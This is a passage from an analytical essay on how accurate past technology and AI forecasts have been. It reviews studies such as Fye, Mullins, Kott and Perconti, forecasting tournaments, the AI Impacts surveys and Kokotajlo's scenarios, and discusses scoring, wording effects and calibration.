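The four best-rated items were the widespread use of computers in business, cheap high-capacity communication, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and various uses for lasers. Computers, satellites and lasers all existed in 1967, so these forecasts mostly extended known technologies. Two of the four worst-rated items were about human hibernation, one for days and the other for months or years, which would have required discoveries that nobody had made.

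The other two failures fit the pattern less well. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives, which already existed, for mining, excavation and power generation. They also expected cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles, which needed better engineering more than a new idea. Albright grouped the forecasts by field, not by how many inventions each needed, so these eight extreme cases are at most weak evidence for the pattern.

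Muehlhauser also tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation had a "great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. He took this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 items to come true, although he found it hard to imagine that they did, given how radical some were. A second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, supports his reading. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%, so their probabilities for the first hundred should have been higher than that.

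If they had given every item 92.5% and 45 came true, their Brier score would be

0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925² ≈ 0.47

Giving every item 50% would have scored 0.25. At 83% per item the score is still 0.39, and even at 65%, the low end of what Muehlhauser thought "great likelihood" might mean, it is 0.29. So the forecasters were overconfident on any of these readings. Their skill is hard to judge because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, and getting 45% right could be impressive for hard questions or poor for easy ones.

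Kahn and Wiener's book could support a better test. Besides the hundred likely innovations and the 25 less likely ones, they listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. Scoring all three lists the same way and comparing the shares that came true would give some indication of how well they told likely innovations from unlikely ones, even though their calibration was bad.

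### Forecasts that had to get the year right

Albright's judges only had to decide whether something had happened by 2000. Many forecasts also name a particular year, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked those years in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, which grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. The project covered 300 technology forecasts, according to Mullins, whose company carried it out.

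Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further ahead. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

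Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes, and only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. They found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but nothing in their data explained why. Events were equally likely to come earlier or later than predicted. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a 2012 extension of the project gave similar results. Method and time horizon again mattered more than most attributes, and forecasts based on quantitative trends were more accurate about timing than those based on opinion.

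In the 2018 study, Mullins also examined whether the same held outside technology. Muehlhauser's employer chose 17 documents, one of which contained no forecasts of its own. From the other 16, analysts extracted 761 forecasts that they thought they could assess, and they established the outcomes of 435. One analyst looked for evidence, usually from at least two sources, and a senior analyst checked the result. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate for all 761 would range from 20% if all the remaining forecasts had failed to 63% if they had all succeeded.

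This time, accuracy did not fall as the forecast period grew longer. Success rates were 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11- to 20-year forecasts, and 36% for longer ones. Mullins concluded that forecasts for one time frame were no more accurate than those for another.

### How often a guess would succeed

The 30% rule gives long forecasts more room for error. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, counting the predicted year, while a 30-year forecast has a 19-year window. Someone who picked years at random would therefore succeed more often with long forecasts.

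Mullins's model of a random guess makes it possible to allow for this. The model assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the longest forecast (36 years) plus the largest dating error left in the data (23 years). For a forecast of *t* years, the chance of a lucky guess is

(1 + 2 × 0.3*t*) / 59

That is 12% at ten years and 35% at 33. Mullins averaged these chances over forecasts of 1 to 36 years and compared every method with the result, 21%. But none of the forecasts looked less than ten years ahead. Without the shorter lengths, the average is 25%. Comparing each time frame with its own level of chance gives a different picture (the last column gives every length within a band equal weight):

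| Years ahead | Forecasts | Success rate | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 124 | 34% | 17% |
| Over 20 | 252 | 37% | 31% |

(The table leaves out 12 forecasts that Mullins removed because their dates were wrong by more than 23 years.)

Ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would have, while forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded only slightly more often than guesses. Forecasting skill may therefore decline over longer horizons even though the success rate stays level.

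The model has other weaknesses, and Muehlhauser did not find it convincing. It assumes that every predicted event happens eventually, but the analysts had a date of occurrence for only 236 of the 423 forecasts, so a real guesser would have done worse than the model implies. Correcting for this would lower every figure in the last column, but it wouldn't change the pattern if similar shares of events failed to happen at each forecast length. Mullins also plotted the dating errors against the length of the forecast and found no trend, which counts against a decline. However, the plot can include only events that have already happened, so it leaves out any still to come that may be decades late.

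Mullins's use of the model is harder to defend. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than a guess, and treated any method not shown to be worse as better. Forecasts from expert opinion therefore counted as better than guessing, even though their success rate was 17% and the rate for guessing was 21%. With the outliers included, in an appendix, the expert rate is 15%, which is significantly worse than chance at the 5% threshold. Forecasts from quantitative trends had a success rate of 49%, clearly better than guessing.

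Fye and colleagues found even worse results for long-range forecasts. Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes their finding of statistical evidence that these forecasts did worse than a random guess. This could happen even if the forecasters weren't systematically wrong. If the earlier model also assumed that each event would occur, the random guess had an advantage that no forecaster has.

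### Trends, experts and the economy

Forecasts based on quantitative trends require past measurements, so they are a rough proxy for forecasts about extending an existing technology. In the 2018 study, 48% of trend forecasts succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion.

But this mostly compares a few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and which also contains the forecast about "wide access". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, the report introduced the Delphi technique, which assembles the conclusions of many experts. Over 100 people contributed, on subjects such as space exploration, scientific breakthroughs and weapons. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations, and a third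 from a NASA report on space. The expert forecasts may have done worse because experts are less accurate than trend lines, or because scientific breakthroughs are harder to forecast than the growth of cities.

Success rates by subject don't help much either:

| Subject | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
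| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

Economic forecasts ranked last, below technology forecasts, even though the economy was not new and had decades of statistics behind it. This suggests that novelty was not the main difficulty. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods, which may explain part of the result. An existing subject with plenty of data can still be hard to forecast if its trend is unsteady.

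Mullins recorded six attributes for each forecast, but not the number of inventions it needed. The rules for preparing the data also removed some of the evidence. The analysts split forecasts containing two claims into separate entries, and they excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" because they considered them unverifiable. Only eight forecasts failed this or any other wording test, but forecasts of this form are the ones in which one transition depends on another.

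### Weapons for 2020

The most favourable results come from military technology. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, gathered other people's predictions about warfare in 2020, published between 1991 and 2000. Their sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army project and a thriller by a serving intelligence officer. They rewrote the predictions as 81 short statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided".

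Ten senior Army scientists, all with doctorates, marked the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if someone anywhere in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average mark was 0.76:

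| Kind of technology | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The first three categories, which mostly concern information, averaged 0.87, while the four concerned with physical effects averaged 0.65. This resembles Albright's result for computers and communication. Kott and Perconti quote his explanation that steady improvements in the power and cost of computing were already apparent in 1967 and made accurate forecasts possible, but they thought the reasons were far from obvious.

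Albright's explanation fits Farmer and Lafond's work on cost trends, and it is the best evidence here that extending a technology is easier than inventing one. The evidence is still indirect, because Kott and Perconti sorted their statements by military function and did not count inventions. Forecasts about information technology might also do well because a new use often needs only new software, whereas an armoured vehicle that travels without touching the ground (another of the 81) needs a lot of new hardware.

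The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the test treats the 81 statements as independent. Several made similar predictions, for example that drones would relay pictures of the battlefield, that ground sensors would link up with drones, and that commanders would click on a map to see drone footage. Many of these came true together once cheap drones and digital networks arrived, so the effective sample size is smaller than 81.

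The figure of 0.76 is probably too generous. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to mark. They also removed caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available". This could count against a careful forecaster, but it also gave full credit for a hedged guess. They had no baseline, and some of the statements look easy, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which comes from a forecast made in the late 1990s. Under their rules, a technology that already existed when the forecaster wrote would have counted as a success.

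Some forecasts on the list are near-opposites. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another predicted that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. Two forecasts about laser weapons conflict in a similar way. Each pair was likely to produce about one success and one failure, whatever happened.

Their study appeared in 2018, so the scientists scored forecasts for 2020 at least two years early. That probably made the result slightly too low.

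### Why the totals differ so much

Success rates for long-range technology forecasts run from 14% (Fye and colleagues) to 76% (Kott and Perconti). Both the forecasts and the scoring rules differed between studies. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have counted this as a success, because the weapon existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure, because the window ran from about 2013 to 2027. If the weapon had appeared in 2024 instead, the verdicts would be reversed.

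The same scores can be summarized in different ways. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.76, while 81% of the statements scored at least 0.5. That share rose to 89% if they counted every statement that pointed to a promising and active area of research, whether or not the technology had arrived.

A judge also has to decide how widely people must use a technology before it counts. In an example from Mullins, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post on past predictions, likewise distinguishes technologies that are feasible or exist as prototypes from those that are commercially viable or popular. Many futurists did not say which of these stages they were predicting.

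Judges have even more freedom when they assess a single futurist, because they often have to find the predictions first. Anyone grading the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein must decide whether a remark about retiring to the Moon also predicted mass space travel, which he did not list separately. The futurist Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions and claimed that 78% were exactly right. In 2014, journalists praised the accuracy of predictions that Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier. Kott and Perconti knew of no count behind that praise, and a journalist can easily quote only the correct predictions.

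Experts can disagree about how to score a single forecast. Eight of Kott and Perconti's assessors scored the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. Most assessors gave 0.5 to the statement that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors.

### Technologies that nobody predicted

All these studies started from written predictions, so forecasters were not penalized for leaving out a technology that later mattered. Kott and Perconti considered this a more serious limitation than the difficulty of scoring predictions. They argued that failing to foresee a technology is as bad as predicting one that never arrives, because a country might first encounter the missed technology when an enemy uses it.

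This omission probably inflates the scores of forecasts of many transitions more than those of forecasts of one. A forecaster who extends a single trend has little to leave out. Someone describing 30 years of change can list the drones and networks already in development, get most of them right, and miss a new kind of technology that changes how armies use all of them. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) warns against relying only on historical data, but MacIntyre's argument implies that more imagination would not remove the problem.

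To measure some of what forecasts omitted, researchers could ask historians to list the most important technologies of 2020 without seeing any forecasts, then check how many appeared in predictions from the 1990s. If the historians also counted the separate inventions each technology had required since 1990, researchers could calculate separate omission rates for technologies that needed one new invention and those that needed several.

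## Forecasts of AI milestones by experts and forecasting panels

Several groups have now asked many people to answer the same precise questions about AI with probabilities, which most old technology forecasts lack. Some respondents forecast both a benchmark score a year or two away and the arrival of machines that can do any human job. The benchmark questions have begun to resolve. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of when machines will be able to do any human job, although some of them are already hard to reconcile with one another.

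### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who were accurate about the next few years held any particular view of the long-range risks.

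By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
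| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% forecast receives 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

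Better language models lay behind all four results, so the results were not independent and count as closer to one surprise than four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 on the specialists'. However closely the results were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the specialists'. The outcome was therefore a surprise for both groups, but it reflects much less badly on the specialists' forecasts.

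By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

In each of these cases, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but which group appears to forecast technology better depends on whether one looks at the AI questions or at those on hydrogen and carbon capture.

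Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A rule that predicts no change will do well on questions where little changes, but it will miss every transition.

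The Institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This is weak evidence that accuracy and long-term forecasts are unrelated. The ranking of individuals is noisy because it rests on only 38 questions, many about things that hardly changed, and noise pulls the correlations towards zero. Still, nobody can yet use the tournament to judge whose forecasts of the distant risks deserve more trust.

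The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The question writers had to appoint a judge because AGI has no published standard like the one for an olympiad medal.

### One year ahead

A forecast over a shorter period leaves less time for surprises. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It found most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to analyse the answers. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply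 than people by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
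| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and almost exact for the other two. So the respondents were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI.

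Their best result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. The pooled forecast was 40%. The measurement also changed slightly, because OpenAI ran the tests behind the 25% figure, while Epoch AI produced the final score. Epoch AI's own best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

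Respondents' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, some based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents noted that companies work hard to raise their scores and that these tend to approach the maximum quickly once progress starts. Both observations were reasonable, but they led to a median forecast of 88%, higher than the 87% of problems that all the models Epoch AI had ever tested had solved between them.

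Respondents underestimated revenue the most, by a factor of nearly two in a single year. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even from the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

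AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act and improve without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

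The forecasts on weapons missed because OpenAI's criteria allowed two routes to the higher rating. A model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that new threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI's analyst thought they were right about this, but the second route alone was enough for the higher rating.

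A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, a few months after people made their forecasts. A question that depends on a company's own classification of something new can become impossible to score within a year.

### Good intervals and few outcomes

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges should have done so. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Across all seven measures, it comes to about 77% of roughly 900 ranges. (Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3%, so the share for that benchmark may rest on the older figure.)

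This is limited evidence of good calibration because the 900 ranges concern only seven outcomes, which makes the effective sample size much closer to seven than to 900. If revenue had only tripled, many more of the revenue ranges would have been right at once, and the respondents would have looked better calibrated with the same forecasts.

The results also do little to show which of the respondents' longer forecasts are right. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to do every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts differed, with the first expecting higher scores on FrontierMath, for example. The second group forecast the five benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

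More benchmark questions might not resolve disagreements about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much a benchmark score implies about real work. Two people can predict the same scores for next year and still be 20 years apart on AGI, so no result on those benchmarks would show which of them was right.

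AI Digest has since opened a 2026 edition of the survey. If its questions follow the same pattern, they will resolve at the end of December 2026, and a second year of results would help to show whether forecasters tend to underestimate revenue or did so only in the first year.

### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes monthly forecasts about AI. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes one round in which the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were low, but the panellists disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.

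*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question, which should resolve at the end of the year, was about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the round was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two.

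METR's January data suggest that these forecasts were cautious from the start. The slowest of its three trends has a doubling time of 196.5 days, which would raise a 1.5-hour horizon to about 3.7 hours by the end of the year. The fastest has a doubling time of 88.6 days and would raise it to about 11 hours. The comparison is rough because METR fitted those trends to its 50% horizon. All three median forecasts were below the slowest trend, even though more than half of the period that trend covers is before 2024.

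In longer-range forecasts by the same panellists, experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters were the least sceptical on this question, although they had been the more sceptical group about AI in the 2022 tournament.

### What "AGI by 2050" means

LEAP panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

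The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if it arrives by then. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Because the experts' 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, it doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who held the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. She would also give it a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, which are the 25% and 75% points if AGI arrives by 2100. Her overall chance would reach 50% around 2057.

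The outcome of this question will be a panel's vote on how to describe AI progress. That avoids having to write a test for a system that nobody has seen, but panellists have to predict both what AI will be like and how the panel will describe it. The two can differ, so being certain that 60% of the panel will call progress "moderate" is not the same as giving moderate progress a 60% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty soon after LEAP began. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the framing of a question that offered panellists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. A commenter on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described an error caused by treating a forecast about the panel's judgement as a forecast about AI, and thanked the Institute for revising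 its report.

### Every task or every occupation

Wording has a much larger effect in the surveys of AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. The surveys ask about two outcomes with almost identical definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when someone could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are met once this is feasible, even if no one has replaced the workers.

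*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some researchers were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The first group's answers implied an even chance by 2047, and the second group's by 2116.

An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The two sets of answers cannot both be right, although no individual researcher need have contradicted herself, because none answered both questions. Tversky and Kahneman's two groups of professional forecasters produced the same kind of reversal in the example of the invasion of Poland.

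AI Impacts said that it did not know why the answers to the two questions differed. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* quotes several possible reasons. Respondents may see the relation between tasks and occupations differently. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who got the question about occupations could allow for wars or bans. Suppose a respondent sees a 30% chance of a disruption that permanently prevents full automation. Her overall forecast reaches 50% only at the date by which she would be 71% sure of full automation if there were no disruption. That date could be much later than her median forecast for a world without disruption.

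The group asked about occupations had also just considered several specific jobs one by one. This may have brought to mind obstacles that the wording "every task" did not. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about dividing an outcome into stages.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested another explanation, that people expect humans to bar AI from at least one job. That would be a sensible forecast of what will happen, but the definition covers only whether someone could build the machines, so researchers who answered this way didn't answer the question AI Impacts had set.

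### What the later survey found

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it emailed nearly 20,000 addresses and analysed answers from 1,580 researchers. The median forecast was now 2042 for AI being able to do every task and 2098 for every occupation. AI Impacts still could not fully explain the gap between the two dates.

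| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years | Second wait divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

The gap has almost halved in years, but the last column suggests that researchers are not settling on a common view. It compares how long the two groups expected to wait, counting from the year of the survey. In 2022, the waits were 38 years for every task and 142 for every occupation. In 2024, they were 18 and 74. Both waits shrank by about half, so researchers asked about occupations still expected to wait about four times as long.

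The ratio was nearly as large for the early part of the forecast. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027, and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The waits are four and 14 years, a ratio of 3.5. The change of wording seems to have stretched the whole timetable, as would happen if every transition in a chain slowed by the same factor.

### How far to trust a date for human-level AI

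In the 2024 survey, the two wordings produced forecasts 56 years apart, a much larger difference than most of those people argue about. LEAP's experts and superforecasters were three years apart. AI Digest's respondents, who used the same definition of "every task" at about the same time as the researchers, had a median of 2030, 12 years earlier than the researchers' 2042. The choice of respondents clearly matters, and Portfolio reports that researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample. But that can't explain the gap between the wordings, since the groups that answered each one came from the same sample.

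The wording of the question also affects what a score would mean. Suppose that machines can do every task, and so every occupation, by 2047. Researchers asked about tasks gave this a 50% chance, for a Brier penalty of 0.25. A straight line between the two dates known for the group asked about occupations gives full automation about a 15% chance by 2047, for a penalty of 0.72. If neither has happened by then, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.02. Either way, one group will look much better than the other, even though AI Impacts decided which question each group got.

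So a median from one of these surveys is poor evidence of what AI researchers believe about the date, let alone of the date itself. Another AI Impacts article, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against giving a single median year. For a simple summary, it suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

The gap does not show which wording is nearer the truth, and both could be badly wrong. It also does not show that transitions cause the difference. Machines that can do all human work are many transitions away, but the researchers also thought they were decades away, and the surveys don't separate the two. Part of the effect might come from the words "task" and "occupation" alone. AI Impacts could test this by asking one group when machines will do every task of a telephone salesperson, and another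 when they will do the job of a telephone salesperson. If the second group expected to wait four times as long as the first, the wording would be a problem for near forecasts as well as distant ones.

Near-term forecasts also have wording problems, as the questions about revenue and persuasion showed, but researchers can check for misreadings soon afterwards, whereas a researcher who misread "full automation of labor" in 2023 may never learn of the mistake. Within a year of the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI had the correct revenue figures and could read the respondents' reasons to see whether they had misunderstood "annualised". It found that nine had clearly understood the term and two clearly had not.

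## Two AI scenarios graded against events: "What 2026 Looks Like" and "AI 2027"

The surveys at least began with fixed questions. In a scenario, the forecasts are scattered through a story, so someone has to pick them out afterwards and decide what counts as a success. Several people, including Kokotajlo, have done this for his two scenarios.

### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on stories of this kind. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He explained that most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards and aren't arranged to prove a point. He often kept a development that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a more plausible one, and he expected the world to diverge from his story quickly.

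He and his co-authors used the same method for *AI 2027*. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts, and later added a second, more hopeful ending.

Always choosing the likeliest next step tends to make a scenario's dates too early, because technical projects often run years late but seldom years early. Suppose each of four transitions is most likely to take one year, but the average is 1.7 years because a few take much longer. A story that gives each transition its likeliest length will end after four years, whereas the average total is 6.8. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its co-authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. If AGI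 arrives in 2029, the story will have been two years too early, but the probabilities behind it may still have been reasonable.

### Three transitions, roughly on time

The 2021 essay forecast three transitions, and all of them happened:

| Transition | When the essay expected it | When it came | Expected route | Actual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generators (chatbots) | 2022 | Late 2022, with ChatGPT | Further training of text predictors | The same |
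| Chain of thought | 2024, but unreliable; longer runs before answering in 2025 | Late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 | "Notes-to-self", with further training | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |
| Agents | 2025 for game-playing agents; 2026 for useful assistants | 2025 for coding and research; 2026 for assistants, in Kokotajlo's view | Training on Diplomacy and other games | Training on coding, mathematics and web research |

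The dates are close, although Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He was also right that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth by 2024. For 2026 he forecast hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, and he now thinks the real number is in the billions.

The second row depends on how one reads the essay. In its chapter for 2024, models write notes to themselves but get distracted and drift into gibberish. In the chapter for 2025, researchers have stopped making models bigger and instead run them for longer before they answer. Someone who knows about o1 can easily recognise it in these passages, but a reader in 2021 might have pictured something different, such as a large program that calls a language model many times.

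Kokotajlo's clearest technical miss was expecting Diplomacy to be the route to agents. He also had the date wrong, since Meta's Cicero played at a high level in 2022, three years before he expected AI to match human experts. Kokotajlo considers this a partial success, because Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, and later admitted that he should have estimated the cost. Processing a game's images is expensive, and companies would earn little from it.

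Kokotajlo was also wrong about chip supply. In the essay, the shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open, and another begins in 2026. Instead, the shortage continued and nearly all the factories were late. He agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build them, but said his predictions contained too few numbers to show how wrong he was. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress often underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo called this a myth and pointed to the spread of chatbots, which he had slightly underestimated. But chatbots spread through software, so they are weak evidence about construction. The essay made few other predictions about physical projects, too few to settle whether Collier is right.

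The largest error was about propaganda. "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that by 2026, AI-driven censorship and persuasion would have divided the internet into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo said that in 2021, many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left. He had assumed that they would continue with AI's help, and that their opponents would build their own internet. Instead, the companies lost interest in this kind of moderation, and some began to support Donald Trump. He had again extended a trend, but this one was political and reversed within five years.

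### Who did the grading

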